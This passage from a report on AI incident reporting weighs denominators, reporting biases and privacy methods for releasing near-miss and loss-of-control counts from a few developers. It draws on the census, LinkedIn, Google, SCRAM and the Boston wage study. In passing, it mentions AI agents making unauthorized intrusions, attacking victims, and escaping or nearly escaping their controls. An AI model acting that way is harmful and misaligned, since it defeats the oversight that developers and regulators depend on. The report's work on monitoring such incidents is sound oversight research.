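*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using self-driving cars in California. Companies that test such cars on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. The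 estimated decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data don't show that the cars became safer. The example still illustrates why a denominator matters, because the same flat count would have meant a flat rate if mileage had also been flat.

AI developers have no obvious equivalent of mileage. The best denominator depends on the type of incident:

| Denominator | Suits | Weakness |
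| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of agent work | Break-ins and other unauthorized actions by agents | Agents may act at very different speeds and have different levels of access |
| Users | Harm to people who use a product | Leaves out internal testing, and counts a rare user the same as a constant one |
| Training runs | Incidents with models still in training | Counts a small experiment the same as a run lasting months |

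Dividing by users would have been especially misleading for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the models were in internal testing. Hours of agent work, including internal work, would be a better denominator for that kind of event. But none of the four fields in California's incident report covers usage, so the custodian would need another source for that data.

Developers might object to providing the denominator. A company may be happy to announce how many users it has, but competitors could learn about its computing capacity and research plans from its hours of internal agent work or number of training runs. The custodian might then have to protect the denominator as well as the incidents.

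Dividing one noisy number by another combines their errors. For moderate errors, a good approximation is:

relative error of the rate = √(relative error of the count² + relative error of the denominator²)

If the count and the denominator each have 28% noise, as the near-miss total does at epsilon 1, the rate has about 40% noise and each developer's combined epsilon is 2. To keep the combined epsilon at 1, the custodian would have to give each figure an epsilon of 0.5. Each figure would then have 57% noise, and the rate would have about 80%. The published denominator would also be negative about 4% of the time, making the rate meaningless.

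Usage may also be more concentrated than incidents. If one developer accounts for half of all agent hours, a cap that includes all of its hours has to be five times the average. At epsilon 1, the noise in the denominator would be 71% instead of 28%.

The custodian can avoid much of this error by using a public figure for usage, which needs no noise and no epsilon. It can also calculate each developer's rate from the exact records, cap the rates, and publish a noisy average. This adds noise only once, and with a cap of twice the average rate, the error is again 28%. But the average gives a small developer's rate the same weight as a large one's, so it describes a typical developer rather than a typical hour of use.

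Even with exact usage figures, the earlier example would be hard to interpret. With twice as many hours, the old rate would have produced 200 near misses, but the actual total was 140. To detect this gap of 60, a reader would double the first quarter's noisy count and compare it with the second quarter's. At epsilon 1 per quarter, the noise in this comparison has a standard deviation of 63, not including any error from near misses the cap removes.

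Researchers who lack usage data can use a substitute. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given eight popular tools, counting older stars for less. After they adjusted for this and for media attention, incidents seemed to become more common from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But stars reflect a tool's popularity with programmers, not the number of fakes people make with it, so the earlier date could be wrong if the two don't rise and fall together.

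### When more reports don't mean less safety

Suppose the developers in the example detect half of their near misses, then install better monitoring that detects three-quarters. The true number of near misses stays at 200, but reports rise from 100 to 150. With exact data, the test needs a rise of only 36%, so it would probably raise an alarm even though safety had not worsened.

Better monitoring could well have this effect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, which found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. They also warn that large numbers of alerts create work for the staff who check them. If a developer's staff fell behind on these checks, it could file fewer reports while its models became more dangerous.

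Incidents that are discovered late make recent periods look safer than they were. Anthropic, for example, found a January 2026 case only in August. In self-driving car data, Abraham and colleagues found that press reports arrived an average of 170 days after the incident. They estimate how many reports are still to come and add that number to recent counts. A custodian could do the same to a noisy total without using more epsilon, as long as it based the estimate on public information. Publishing a total corrected with the actual late reports would use more epsilon.

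A new legal definition can change the incident count even if the models stay the same. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misaligned AI behavior, finds that nearly all of the incidents it examines appear to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the legal question open. A wider definition could therefore raise the total sharply. The custodian could link the old series to the new one by counting one year's incidents under both definitions, but the two counts would have to share the privacy budget.

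The counting rule affects the test as well as the total. Suppose each underlying failure leads to three reports, perhaps because an agent attacks three victims in the same way. Then 100 reports come from only about 33 independent failures, so chance variation is larger than the Poisson formula gives. The detectable rise with exact data increases from 36% to 64%. With developer-level protection at epsilon 1 per quarter, it increases from 107% to about 120%. Grouping related reports before counting them would make the test more reliable, provided the custodian used the same grouping rule every year.

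Finally, the reports may cover only some of the incidents that occur. Criminologists call unreported crime the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to incidents that developers don't disclose. It notes that a dataset from the research organization Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025, two months before the earliest incident that developers have disclosed. It argues that regulators would also need a count of the cases that developers contained before they could judge whether controls are working.

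Press coverage is a poor substitute for complete reporting. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collisions that companies had to report to California. The correlation was only 0.123, and at most 0.199 after allowing for delays of up to six months. The pattern changed at five points in the official data, and only two of those changes appeared in the media data. Some disagreement is natural because the two sources don't cover exactly the same events. Still, the comparison suggests that readers could learn more from a moderately noisy total of mandatory reports than from an exact count of news stories.

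Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone can't show whether a risk is growing, and propose that panels of experts interpret the counts. The experts could check whether a company had expanded into new areas, changed its monitoring or withdrawn a product. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited because they illustrate it with their own reading of the records and don't test an independent panel. A panel with access to the original reports could also check for repeated failures and late discoveries, which noisy totals would hide.

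Confidentiality can affect how many incidents developers report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It contrasts this with European aviation, where the law provides for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects fair treatment of people who report, and requires identifying details to be removed. If AI developers reported more near misses because of a stronger privacy guarantee, the first totals published under it would rise, and readers could mistake the increase in reporting for a decline in safety.

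## What has happened when agencies and companies published figures with noise?

No agency or exchange is known to have published AI incident totals with noise, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Business statistics are the closest match because a few large firms can dominate a total, just as a developer with many near misses can. The 2020 US census and two releases by technology companies are better known, but they used data from millions of people and protected individuals rather than firms.

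### Job counts with a few very large employers

The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts jobs and wages at establishments, or single business locations. Webb and colleagues tested whether noise could replace the suppression that the census currently relies on. Establishments can range from an ice cream shop with a handful of employees to Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 in one California county. Noise large enough to hide whether Disneyland is in the data would make the county's job figures meaningless, but with only enough noise to hide one employee, the figures would reveal the resort's size almost exactly.

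In the study's artificial data for New Jersey, the largest of about 208,000 establishments has 7,629 employees. With the share of the privacy budget that the study gives to a table of detailed industries, the noise needed to hide this establishment works out to a standard deviation of about 14,500 jobs, while the median detailed industry in the state has only 1,530 jobs. Webb and colleagues call the results of ordinary differential privacy "fairly useless", even with more than 200,000 establishments in the data.

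Their alternative hides an establishment's exact size within an interval, but doesn't try to hide that the establishment exists, since shops and theme parks advertise. Two possible values are neighbors if their square roots differ by no more than a chosen distance, 0.5 for employment. An establishment with 3 employees gets an interval of 1.5 to 5, and one with 36,000 gets 35,811 to 36,190. The interval widens as the establishment grows, but shrinks as a percentage of its size. This matches what outsiders can find out anyway, because they can roughly count a small shop's staff, and large companies publish rounded figures.

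A parameter called mu replaces epsilon, and a larger mu means less protection. When mu is 1, telling two neighboring values apart is as hard as telling whether a single random draw came from a bell curve centered on 0 or one centered on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1.

The simpler of the study's two methods takes the square root of a total, adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of distance ÷ mu, and squares the result. It then subtracts a small constant so the answer is right on average. The second method makes a noisy estimate of each establishment's size and uses these estimates to set a likely upper limit for the largest establishment in a group. It then scales the noise to that limit instead of the group's total. This helps most when no single establishment dominates the group.

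Webb and colleagues tested both methods on confidential QCEW records from one state and quarter, with an overall mu of about 2.28. At that setting, an attacker who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms can correctly detect the alternative value at most 74% of the time. The table gives the median error in jobs, with the middle half of errors in brackets:

| Group | Square-root method | Second method |
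| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole state | −6,198 | −118 |
| Broad industries in the state | −293 (−1,083 to −233) | −48 (−100 to 24) |
| Detailed industries in the state | −9 (−32 to 8) | −1 (−14 to 12) |
| Counties | −252 (−420 to −143) | −11 (−64 to 27) |
| Detailed industries in a county | −1 (−7 to 4) | −1 (−6 to 5) |

The figures for all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true values. The errors in the last row are small in absolute terms but larger as percentages because the groups are small. In the artificial New Jersey data, a typical detailed industry in a county has 84 jobs, so an error of 6 would be about 7%. The average county error with the second method was −4,331 jobs, which is difficult to reconcile with an error of −118 for the whole state, so the medians are probably a better guide.

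### The same guarantee for near misses

The square-root method would work well on the ten developers' 100 near misses. With a distance of 0.5 and mu 1, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 10, compared with 28 for developer-level protection at epsilon 1. The custodian also wouldn't need a cap, so A's jump from 20 near misses to 60 would show up in the total. By the same test as before, a reader could detect a rise of about 52% from one quarter to the next, compared with 36% for exact totals and 107% for developer-level protection. These figures are calculated from the invented counts and are not results from the study.

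The noise is lower because the method hides much less. A's interval would run from about 16 to 25, so readers would have trouble learning its exact count but could tell that it had many near misses. For a count of zero, the interval runs only from 0 to 0.25, which contains no other whole number, so the protection against telling zero from one is half as strong as the stated mu implies. At the mu of 2.28 in the QCEW test, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms could detect a developer's single incident up to 99.8% of the time.

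That is acceptable for employment, because nobody needs to hide that a shop has staff. For a developer, whether it has had one loss of control or none may be the most sensitive fact in the file. The custodian could raise the distance to 1 so that zero and one become neighbors, but the noise in the total of 100 would then have a standard deviation of 20, and most of the advantage over developer-level protection would be lost.

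This method is therefore more promising for near misses than for critical safety incidents. If people already know that every developer has near misses, hiding the exact number may be enough.

### Weaker protection for larger contributors

Another approach still aims to hide a contributor's whole record, but the strength of the protection varies with the record's size. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) defines a public rule that gives the privacy loss for any possible record. Each firm can look up its own loss, but the custodian doesn't publish the losses of actual firms because they would reveal the firms' sizes.

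Seeman and colleagues' method, unit splitting, cuts each large record into pieces below a fixed size and adds only enough noise to hide one piece. Under the group privacy rule, a firm's epsilon grows in proportion to its number of pieces. Seeman and colleagues mainly use rho, another measure of privacy loss, which grows with the square of that number.

Suppose the custodian splits near misses into pieces of up to five, with epsilon 1 per piece. The noise in the total of 100 has a standard deviation of 7, and no cap cuts anything off. The developers' guarantees would differ widely:

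| Developer | Near misses | Pieces | Epsilon, at most | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| E | 10 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| A | 20 | 4 | 4 | 98% |
| A after its surge | 60 | 12 | 12 | 99.9994% |

The last column shows how sure an outsider could become that the developer had reported these near misses rather than none. If each piece held one near miss, this method would be the same as incident-level protection, so unit splitting covers the range between the two guarantees.

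Seeman and colleagues tested the method on artificial records from the Census Bureau that imitate its County Business Patterns, which are statistics on local businesses. When they used ordinary differential privacy and capped large values, most errors in employment and payroll totals were above 5%, whichever cap they chose. Splitting gave far smaller errors. On separate simulated data, the median error was 10%, while fewer than 1% of records had weaker protection than the basic level.

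That last result doesn't carry over to AI. One developer out of ten is already 10% of the field, and in the example above, seven of the ten have more than five near misses and so get a weaker privacy guarantee.

The privacy loss can also become very large when contributors vary a lot in size. In *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024) give an example in which businesses are split into pieces of up to 10 employees. A technology firm with 10,000 employees has 1,000 pieces, so its rho is a million times that of a shop with 5. They reduce this gap by using noise with fatter tails, which makes very large errors more common. The privacy loss then grows much more slowly with size, but small contributors can lose more privacy.

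This trade would rarely be worthwhile for AI developers. If the custodian used one of the method's fat-tailed distributions with the same standard deviation of 7, A's epsilon after the surge would fall from 12 to 9.6. But when A has its usual 20 near misses, its epsilon would rise from 4 to 5.6, and E's would rise from 2 to 3.9. The method is designed for records that differ by factors of thousands, and developers' near-miss counts probably don't vary that much.

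Finley and colleagues argue that it is fair to protect the largest contributors least, because large firms often have to publish similar information anyway, so an additional disclosure harms them less. This is partly true for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of many of their own incidents. Webb and colleagues object that giving some firms strictly weaker guarantees is hard to defend as public policy.

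The objection seems stronger for incidents than for jobs. The rule would give the weakest protection to the developer with the most reported near misses, which may not be the largest company but the one with the best monitoring or the most willingness to report. A developer could also improve its guarantee by filing fewer reports, when the custodian wants more. Basing the rule on revenue or computing power would remove that incentive, but the custodian would need a cap for each size class, and a class might contain only two or three companies.

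### The 2020 census

The 2020 census, which covered about 331 million people, is the largest and most disputed use of differential privacy. The Census Bureau used it to protect each person's record. Its TopDown algorithm added whole-number noise from a bell curve to counts at every level from the nation down to the census block. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the counts at each level summed to those at the level above, while keeping state populations exact.

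For the tables used to draw voting districts, the bureau chose an epsilon of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing units, with a very small delta. An epsilon of 17.14 allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 28 million. The bureau divided this epsilon among many tables and geographic levels, so a single block count reveals much less than that, but the formal limit on what all the tables together can reveal is weak. A test file from April 2021 had used 10.3 for data on people, and the bureau raised the figure after data users complained about accuracy.

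Some of the complaints were about bias. Columbia Gorge News reported that the noise tends to increase rural counts and reduce urban ones. This is partly because published counts can't be negative, which makes the counts for sparsely populated places too high on average. Since the state total is fixed, the counts for other places have to be lower.

Alabama sued the Census Bureau in 2021, claiming that differential privacy would interfere with its new political maps. The bureau replied that the law required it to protect confidentiality, and that suppressing figures or swapping more households would damage the data more for the same protection. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that a federal court dismissed the case without prejudice and that a later suit sought to ban the method from the 2030 census.

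Independent studies reached different conclusions about accuracy, partly because they examined different files. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the April 2021 test file and found that it undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts and made it harder to draw districts of equal population. *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) found that the final algorithm was about as accurate as the swapping used in earlier censuses. The algorithm's errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. The later study is a better guide to the published census because it evaluates the method closer to its final form.

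The dispute continued after accuracy improved. On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to use only much older methods. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that the order bans both agencies from using statistical noise to protect privacy. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, who advocated abandoning the method, had written that the government replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". The Census Bureau had announced its decision to use differential privacy in December 2018, during the first Trump administration.

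*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a guest post also signed by other researchers in the field, argues that the order will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Early evidence supports the prediction of fewer statistics. Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Quinterno (2026) writes in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that the bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of its American Community Survey.

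The order doesn't apply to California, New York or Illinois, or to a private exchange such as SAFE, but it shows that a custodian can lose permission to use noise for political reasons, even after the method has worked about as well as the one it replaced. An incident total could attract similar criticism, particularly if the noise turned three incidents into one and a politician asked why the state was publishing a number it knew to be wrong.

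### LinkedIn's hiring reports and Google's mobility reports

In 2020, LinkedIn began publishing monthly lists of the employers that were hiring most in a country, region or industry. Rogers, Rivera Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale*, describe how the company added the noise. LinkedIn had more than 690 million members, and the protected unit was one hire. For each list, the system took these steps:

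1. Count the hires at each employer over three months, and take the 1,000 employers with the highest counts.
2. Add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 to each count, which uses an epsilon of 0.6.
3. Drop every employer whose noisy count is below a noisy threshold of about 40, and keep at most 20 of the rest.
4. Add noise to those employers' counts for the previous three months, which uses another 0.6, and publish the growth as a percentage.

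Each list therefore has an epsilon of 1.2, with a tiny delta. A hire appears in four lists on each date, for a total of 4.8, because LinkedIn publishes them by country and by region, both for all industries together and for each industry. The lists also overlap in time, so a hire counts toward the current period in three monthly lists and toward the comparison period in three more. This could bring its combined epsilon to about 14 for the employer lists alone.

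Readers lost the exact counts, every employer below the threshold and everything after the top 20. The noise was small for the remaining employers, since a standard deviation of 2.4 is only 6% of a count of 40. If a custodian used the same noise to publish how many of ten developers had lost control of a model, the standard deviation would be 24% of the highest possible count. A list of developers ranked by near misses would probably be empty, since even developer A's 20 near misses are far below the threshold.

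The more important difference is that LinkedIn chose to protect any one person's new job, which leaves a company that hired thousands of people with almost no protection. Its lists name employers and rank them by hiring. The equivalent for AI incidents would be a public ranking of developers by name, with noise that hides any single incident. A custodian could truthfully call that ranking differentially private at epsilon 1.2.

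LinkedIn also published the skills most in demand, but Rogers and colleagues write that they can't give an overall guarantee for that list because an earlier step, which removed common skills such as Microsoft Word, used the data without differential privacy. A custodian that merges duplicate reports or sorts them into categories by hand could make the same mistake. If removing one developer's reports could change how the custodian classifies another's, the guarantee has to cover the classification too.

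Google's mobility reports, which began in April 2020, showed how visits to places such as shops, parks and workplaces had changed during the pandemic. Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports*. The data came from users who had turned on Location History, and Google did not publish how many there were. The method protected each user's data for a single day, with a total epsilon of 2.64. For a user who appeared every day, the total epsilon over 30 days could be up to about 79.

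Google left out regions smaller than three square kilometers and any figure with a noisy count below 100 users. It published percentage changes from a baseline in early 2020 rather than the number of visits. These percentages were enough to show a large fall in travel across a city. An industry with ten developers could not meet a minimum of 100 contributors, whatever epsilon the custodian chose.

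### What would work with six to ten developers?

| Case | Unit protected | Privacy setting | Contributors | What readers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QCEW test (Webb and colleagues) | An establishment's size, within an interval | Mu of about 2.28 | More than 10 million establishments nationally; one state tested | Accuracy in the smallest groups |
| County Business Patterns test (Seeman and colleagues) | An establishment, with less protection for larger ones | Rho that grows with the square of the number of pieces | Artificial records | Some accuracy in detailed industries |
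| 2020 census | One person | Epsilon 17.14 for data on people | About 331 million people | Accuracy in small places |
| LinkedIn | One hire | Epsilon 1.2 per list, 4.8 per date | More than 690 million members | Exact counts and smaller employers |
| Google | One user's day | Epsilon 2.64 per day | Number not published; about 100 or more per figure | Visit counts and small regions |
| Near-miss example | One developer | Epsilon 1 per total | 6 to 10 developers | Noise equal to 28% to 47% of the total |

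None of the five real cases gives a large contributor the strong protection that developers might expect from the term "differential privacy". The census and the company releases protect one person among millions. The two business methods were designed because protecting every establishment equally had failed, even with hundreds of thousands of establishments in the data. This is fairly strong evidence that a custodian with only ten developers can't solve the problem of small numbers by choosing a better algorithm.

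These releases were also accurate because the datasets were large. Census users can combine many blocks into a district, and the random errors partly cancel. LinkedIn and Google could discard small counts and still have plenty to publish. A custodian with data from only ten developers could form larger groups only by combining years, and discarding small counts would remove most of its table.

The lessons about preparing a release do carry over. The Census Bureau ran its new system on 2010 data and published the results, which let outsiders find problems before the real release. A custodian of confidential incident reports couldn't publish the exact figures for comparison, but it could run its method on invented reports and show lawmakers how much the noise changes the totals. Before setting the privacy budget, it could also ask developers and researchers which figures they need, much as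 the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* invited data users to take part in planning for 2030.

The rural bias is a reason to publish the noisy total unchanged, even if it is negative, with its margin of error. Readers may find "−1, give or take 4" odd, but they can average it correctly with later years. Replacing it with zero would bring back the bias. If the public distrusts noise, the custodian could lead with the range, "between 0 and 3 incidents", as long as it also published the original figure for researchers.

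## Who should hold the records and add the noise?

The Census Bureau, LinkedIn and Google each held the exact data and added the noise themselves before publishing. This is called the central model, and it requires everyone in the data to trust whoever holds it. If developers don't want anyone else to hold a full record of their near misses, they could instead use the local model, in which each developer adds noise before sharing its numbers. They could also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of several developers' numbers.

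The table compares the options for the ten developers in the earlier example, with developer-level protection at epsilon 1. The noise columns give standard deviations calculated for this example. The yes-or-no count is the number of developers that lost control of a model, and the near-miss total counts at most 20 per developer.

| Arrangement | Who else sees a developer's exact count | Noise in the yes-or-no count | Noise in the near-miss total | What has to hold for it to work |
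| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator as custodian | The regulator | 1.4 | 28 | The regulator keeps the files safe and adds the noise properly |
| Independent custodian | The custodian | 1.4 | 28 | The same, and the law protects the custodian's files |
| Local model | Nobody | 3.0 | 89 | Developers report honestly with little outside checking |
| Secure aggregation with joint noise | Nobody | 1.5 to 2.0 | 30 to 40 | The same, and the bodies that run the servers don't pool their data |

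### A regulator or an independent custodian

A regulator and an independent custodian would need to add the same amount of noise, but they can do different things with the exact records. A regulator can question a developer about a suspicious report and use its legal powers to investigate. Those powers also give developers a reason to report as little as possible. An independent custodian that can't punish anyone may hear about more near misses, which is the idea behind SAFE.

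It may be hard to find a willing custodian. Employers in Boston agreed in principle to share payroll data for a study of the wage gap, but the organizations asked to hold the data feared lawsuits against the employers and themselves (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024, *PETs in Practice*). Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies, for their part, often refused to share data on cyberattacks through a third party because it could suffer a breach or disclose the data by accident.

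Hackers would want a file of AI near misses because it would describe how models had nearly escaped their controls. Litigants would want it too, and a court could order a private custodian to hand it over unless a statute protected it.

### Noise added by each developer

Survey researchers have long used randomized response, a form of the local model. Each person makes a private random draw that determines whether they answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully or falsely, so no single answer proves the truth about the person who gave it. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (Karmakar and Ghosh, 2025) reports that organizations have more recently used the technique to turn real personal data into synthetic data that they can store and share.

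Suppose the custodian asks the ten developers whether they lost control of a model this year, and the true number is six. At epsilon 1, randomized response works like this:

1. Each developer tells the truth with probability e ÷ (1 + e), or 73.1%, and gives the opposite answer with probability 26.9%. A "yes" is then 2.72 times as likely from a developer that lost control of a model as from one that didn't, which is the most that epsilon 1 allows.
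2. On average, the six developers give 6 × 0.731 = 4.39 "yes" answers and the other four give 4 × 0.269 = 1.08, for a total of about 5.46.
3. The custodian corrects for the false answers with the formula: estimate = (number of "yes" answers − 10 × 0.269) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269). A total of 5.46 gives the right answer, 6.
4. Each answer has a variance of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so ten answers have a variance of 1.97 and a standard deviation of 1.40. Dividing by 0.462, as the formula does, gives 3.0.

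The number of "yes" answers is a whole number, so the custodian would never get an estimate of exactly 6. Five "yes" answers give an estimate of 5.0, six give 7.2, and eight give 11.5, which is more than the number of developers.

For near misses, each developer has to add noise with a standard deviation of 28 to its own count. When the custodian adds up the ten noisy counts, the errors partly cancel, but the noise in the total still has a standard deviation of 28 × √10, or 89, while the true total is only 100. The developers could reduce the standard deviation to about 66 if each one randomly rounded its count to 0 or 20 and then applied randomized response to the result. A count of 15, for example, would be rounded to 20 three times out of four.

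Adding developers helps less in the local model than in the central model, because the noise in the total grows with the square root of their number. If the cap is twice the average count, the noise falls below 10% of the total with 29 developers in the central model, and with about 800 in the local model with Laplace noise. The local model is therefore a poor choice for frontier AI.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

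Suppose developers A, B and C want to reveal only their combined number of near misses. Each adds a random number from 0 to 999, called a mask, to its own count and keeps only the last three digits of the result. Each then sends the masked count to one server and the mask to another.

| Developer | Near misses | Mask | Masked count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 613 | 633 |
| B | 17 | 248 | 265 |
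| C | 15 | 992 | 7 |
| Sum, without thousands | 52 | 853 | 905 |

C's masked count is 7 because 15 + 992 = 1,007. Each server reveals only its sum, and the difference between the two sums is 905 − 853 = 52. Whatever C's true count is, its masked count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so neither server can learn anything about C's count unless the two share their data.

The total is exact, so A can still subtract its own 20 and find that B and C had 32 between them. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (Bestavros, 2019) explains that secure computation reveals nothing about the inputs beyond what the output reveals, and that how much the output reveals is a separate question for methods such as differential privacy.

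To deal with this, each developer can add a little noise before the mask. If A, B and C add +6, −2 and +5, the same steps give 61 instead of 52. With ten developers, each one's noise needs a standard deviation of only 8.9, because the ten amounts can add up to the same Laplace noise a custodian would have added. Some other kinds of noise can also be divided this way. In a doctoral thesis, Nielsen describes one, the Arete distribution, which is more accurate than Laplace noise when epsilon is large.

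In practice, the noise has to be slightly larger because each developer knows its own share and can subtract it. The other nine shares have to be enough by themselves, which raises the standard deviation of the total from 28 to 30. To keep the guarantee even if five developers pool their shares or skip the noise, the other five shares must be enough, which raises it to 40.

The servers can also add the noise. Divvi Up's *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy* describes working software in which contributors split their data between separate servers and the servers add noise. If two servers each add the full amount, so that one dishonest server can't remove the protection, the standard deviation is again 40.

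A third option is a shuffler, a service that mixes up the contributors' messages so that nobody can tell who sent which. *Pure Differential Privacy from Secure Intermediaries* (2021) notes that the error of one such method grows as 1 ÷ epsilon, as in the central model, but only under the looser definition with a delta above zero. That result doesn't give the size of the error for ten developers.

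### SCRAM and the Boston wage study

Companies have already used secure aggregation for data about as sensitive as incident reports. At MIT, de Castro, Lo and colleagues developed SCRAM, a platform that combines companies' figures on their losses from cyberattacks (*SCRAM*, 2020). The system computes on encrypted data, and every company must then use its own secret key to help decrypt the result, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. This would be awkward for a regulator, because a developer could block a total it disliked by withholding its key.

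MIT News reports that the first run covered seven companies and 50 incidents. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, gives the number of companies as six, which is probably right because Reynolds helped build the platform. The results showed which security failures had cost the group the most, including three with total losses of more than $1 million each.

Reynolds and colleagues then ran the platform with 25 large firms. The computation produced 161 figures, including the number of incidents, the total losses, the losses linked to each of 22 security measures, and the number of incidents in each of five size bands. They don't mention adding noise.

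With so many exact figures from so few firms, an attacker could try to solve for individual records. In an MIT thesis, Magrefty (2024) used linear programming to extract sensitive information about individual parties from SCRAM's outputs. Magrefty proposed new guarantees based partly on differential privacy, along with a version of randomized response designed for small datasets. Pence (2022), in *Beyond Cryptography*, had looked for an alternative to differential privacy because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise. A custodian of AI near misses would face the same two constraints.

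The Boston wage study uses almost the same method as the example with three developers. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the steps:

1. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes one of them.
2. Each employer adds random masks to its pay totals and sends the masked totals to a server at Boston University. It also sends the masks, encrypted so that only the council can read them.
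3. The server adds up the masked totals.
4. The council decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts them from the server's sum.

The council receives exact sums of earnings by gender, ethnicity and job category, with no noise added. The system releases a result only when there are at least five contributors. Lapets and colleagues left differential privacy for future work.

Between 40 and 70 employers took part in each of the first two rounds, in 2015 and 2016. The 2017 round covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues. The 2025 round covered 101 organizations and 125,000 employees, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

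Exact sums are less risky with 100 employers than with ten developers. But the Boston team also used the system for a group about the size of the AI industry. In March 2018, nine companies used it to combine four figures on their dealings with minority-owned businesses, again with no mention of noise.

Secure aggregation can also work under a legal mandate. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* reports that the state chose the university to build a platform for statewide wage reports, under a law that requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit data.

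The Boston project needed little computing power, but it took two years to launch, partly because many employers needed help to understand and trust the method. AI developers would need less help with the cryptography, but they would still have to agree in advance on what to count, because the organizers can't add a question once a session has started. A custodian with the original reports could count something new later.

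### Would anyone notice a false report?

Secure aggregation keeps the numbers that developers enter private, but it does not check whether they are true. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which describes a way to add up private data such as records of security incidents, explicitly assumes that no participant supplies incorrect data.

Even honest mistakes cause problems. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that one firm entered its data in the wrong format in SCRAM's first run, which made the analysis worse. In the Boston project with nine companies, one company had a figure above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team fixed the problem during the session, but in doing so learned that this company's figure was above the limit. Lapets and colleagues say public earnings reports had already made this clear.

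Deliberate omissions are harder to find. The 25 firms in the later SCRAM run had expected the group's losses to be much larger. Several suggested that the firms willing to take part had better security. That may be right, but unreported losses would also have lowered the reported total, and the researchers couldn't examine individual records to tell the difference.

Suppose Developer A has 20 near misses every quarter and starts reporting zero. A custodian with exact records would see the drop immediately. In the local model, the custodian would see A's count only after noise with a standard deviation of 28 had been added. Even if it knew A's usual count, it would need about three years of quarterly reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By then, A's combined epsilon would be at least 12. With secure aggregation, the custodian would see only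 the noisy total, and a drop in the true total from 100 to 80 would be smaller than the noise.

Randomized response even gives a dishonest developer extra influence. If a developer that lost control of a model always answers "no", it lowers the estimate by an average of 1.58 instead of 1, because the custodian's formula also subtracts 0.269 to correct for false "yes" answers, which this developer never gives. The custodian couldn't prove that the developer lied, since an honest developer in the same position would answer "no" 27% of the time.

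A custodian that never sees the reports can't investigate what happened, merge two reports of the same event, or notice that three developers' agents escaped through the same flaw. These details may matter more for safety than the total.

### Audits, commitments and proofs

The most direct check on a developer's reports is for an auditor to compare them with the developer's logs. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of proposals for what developers should tell governments and others, suggests independent auditors approved by regulators and legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

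An auditor could detect hidden near misses without reading every flagged event. Suppose A's monitoring system flagged 1,000 events in a quarter, and A hid 15 near misses among them. An auditor who examined 100 of the events at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15.

But the auditor has to see exact records, so developers would again have to trust an outsider. They could limit the risk by having the auditor work on their premises and take no copies. Audits also take skilled staff, and they can't find events that the logs missed. If the auditor publicly announced that A had underreported, this would reveal something about A that the noise was supposed to hide.

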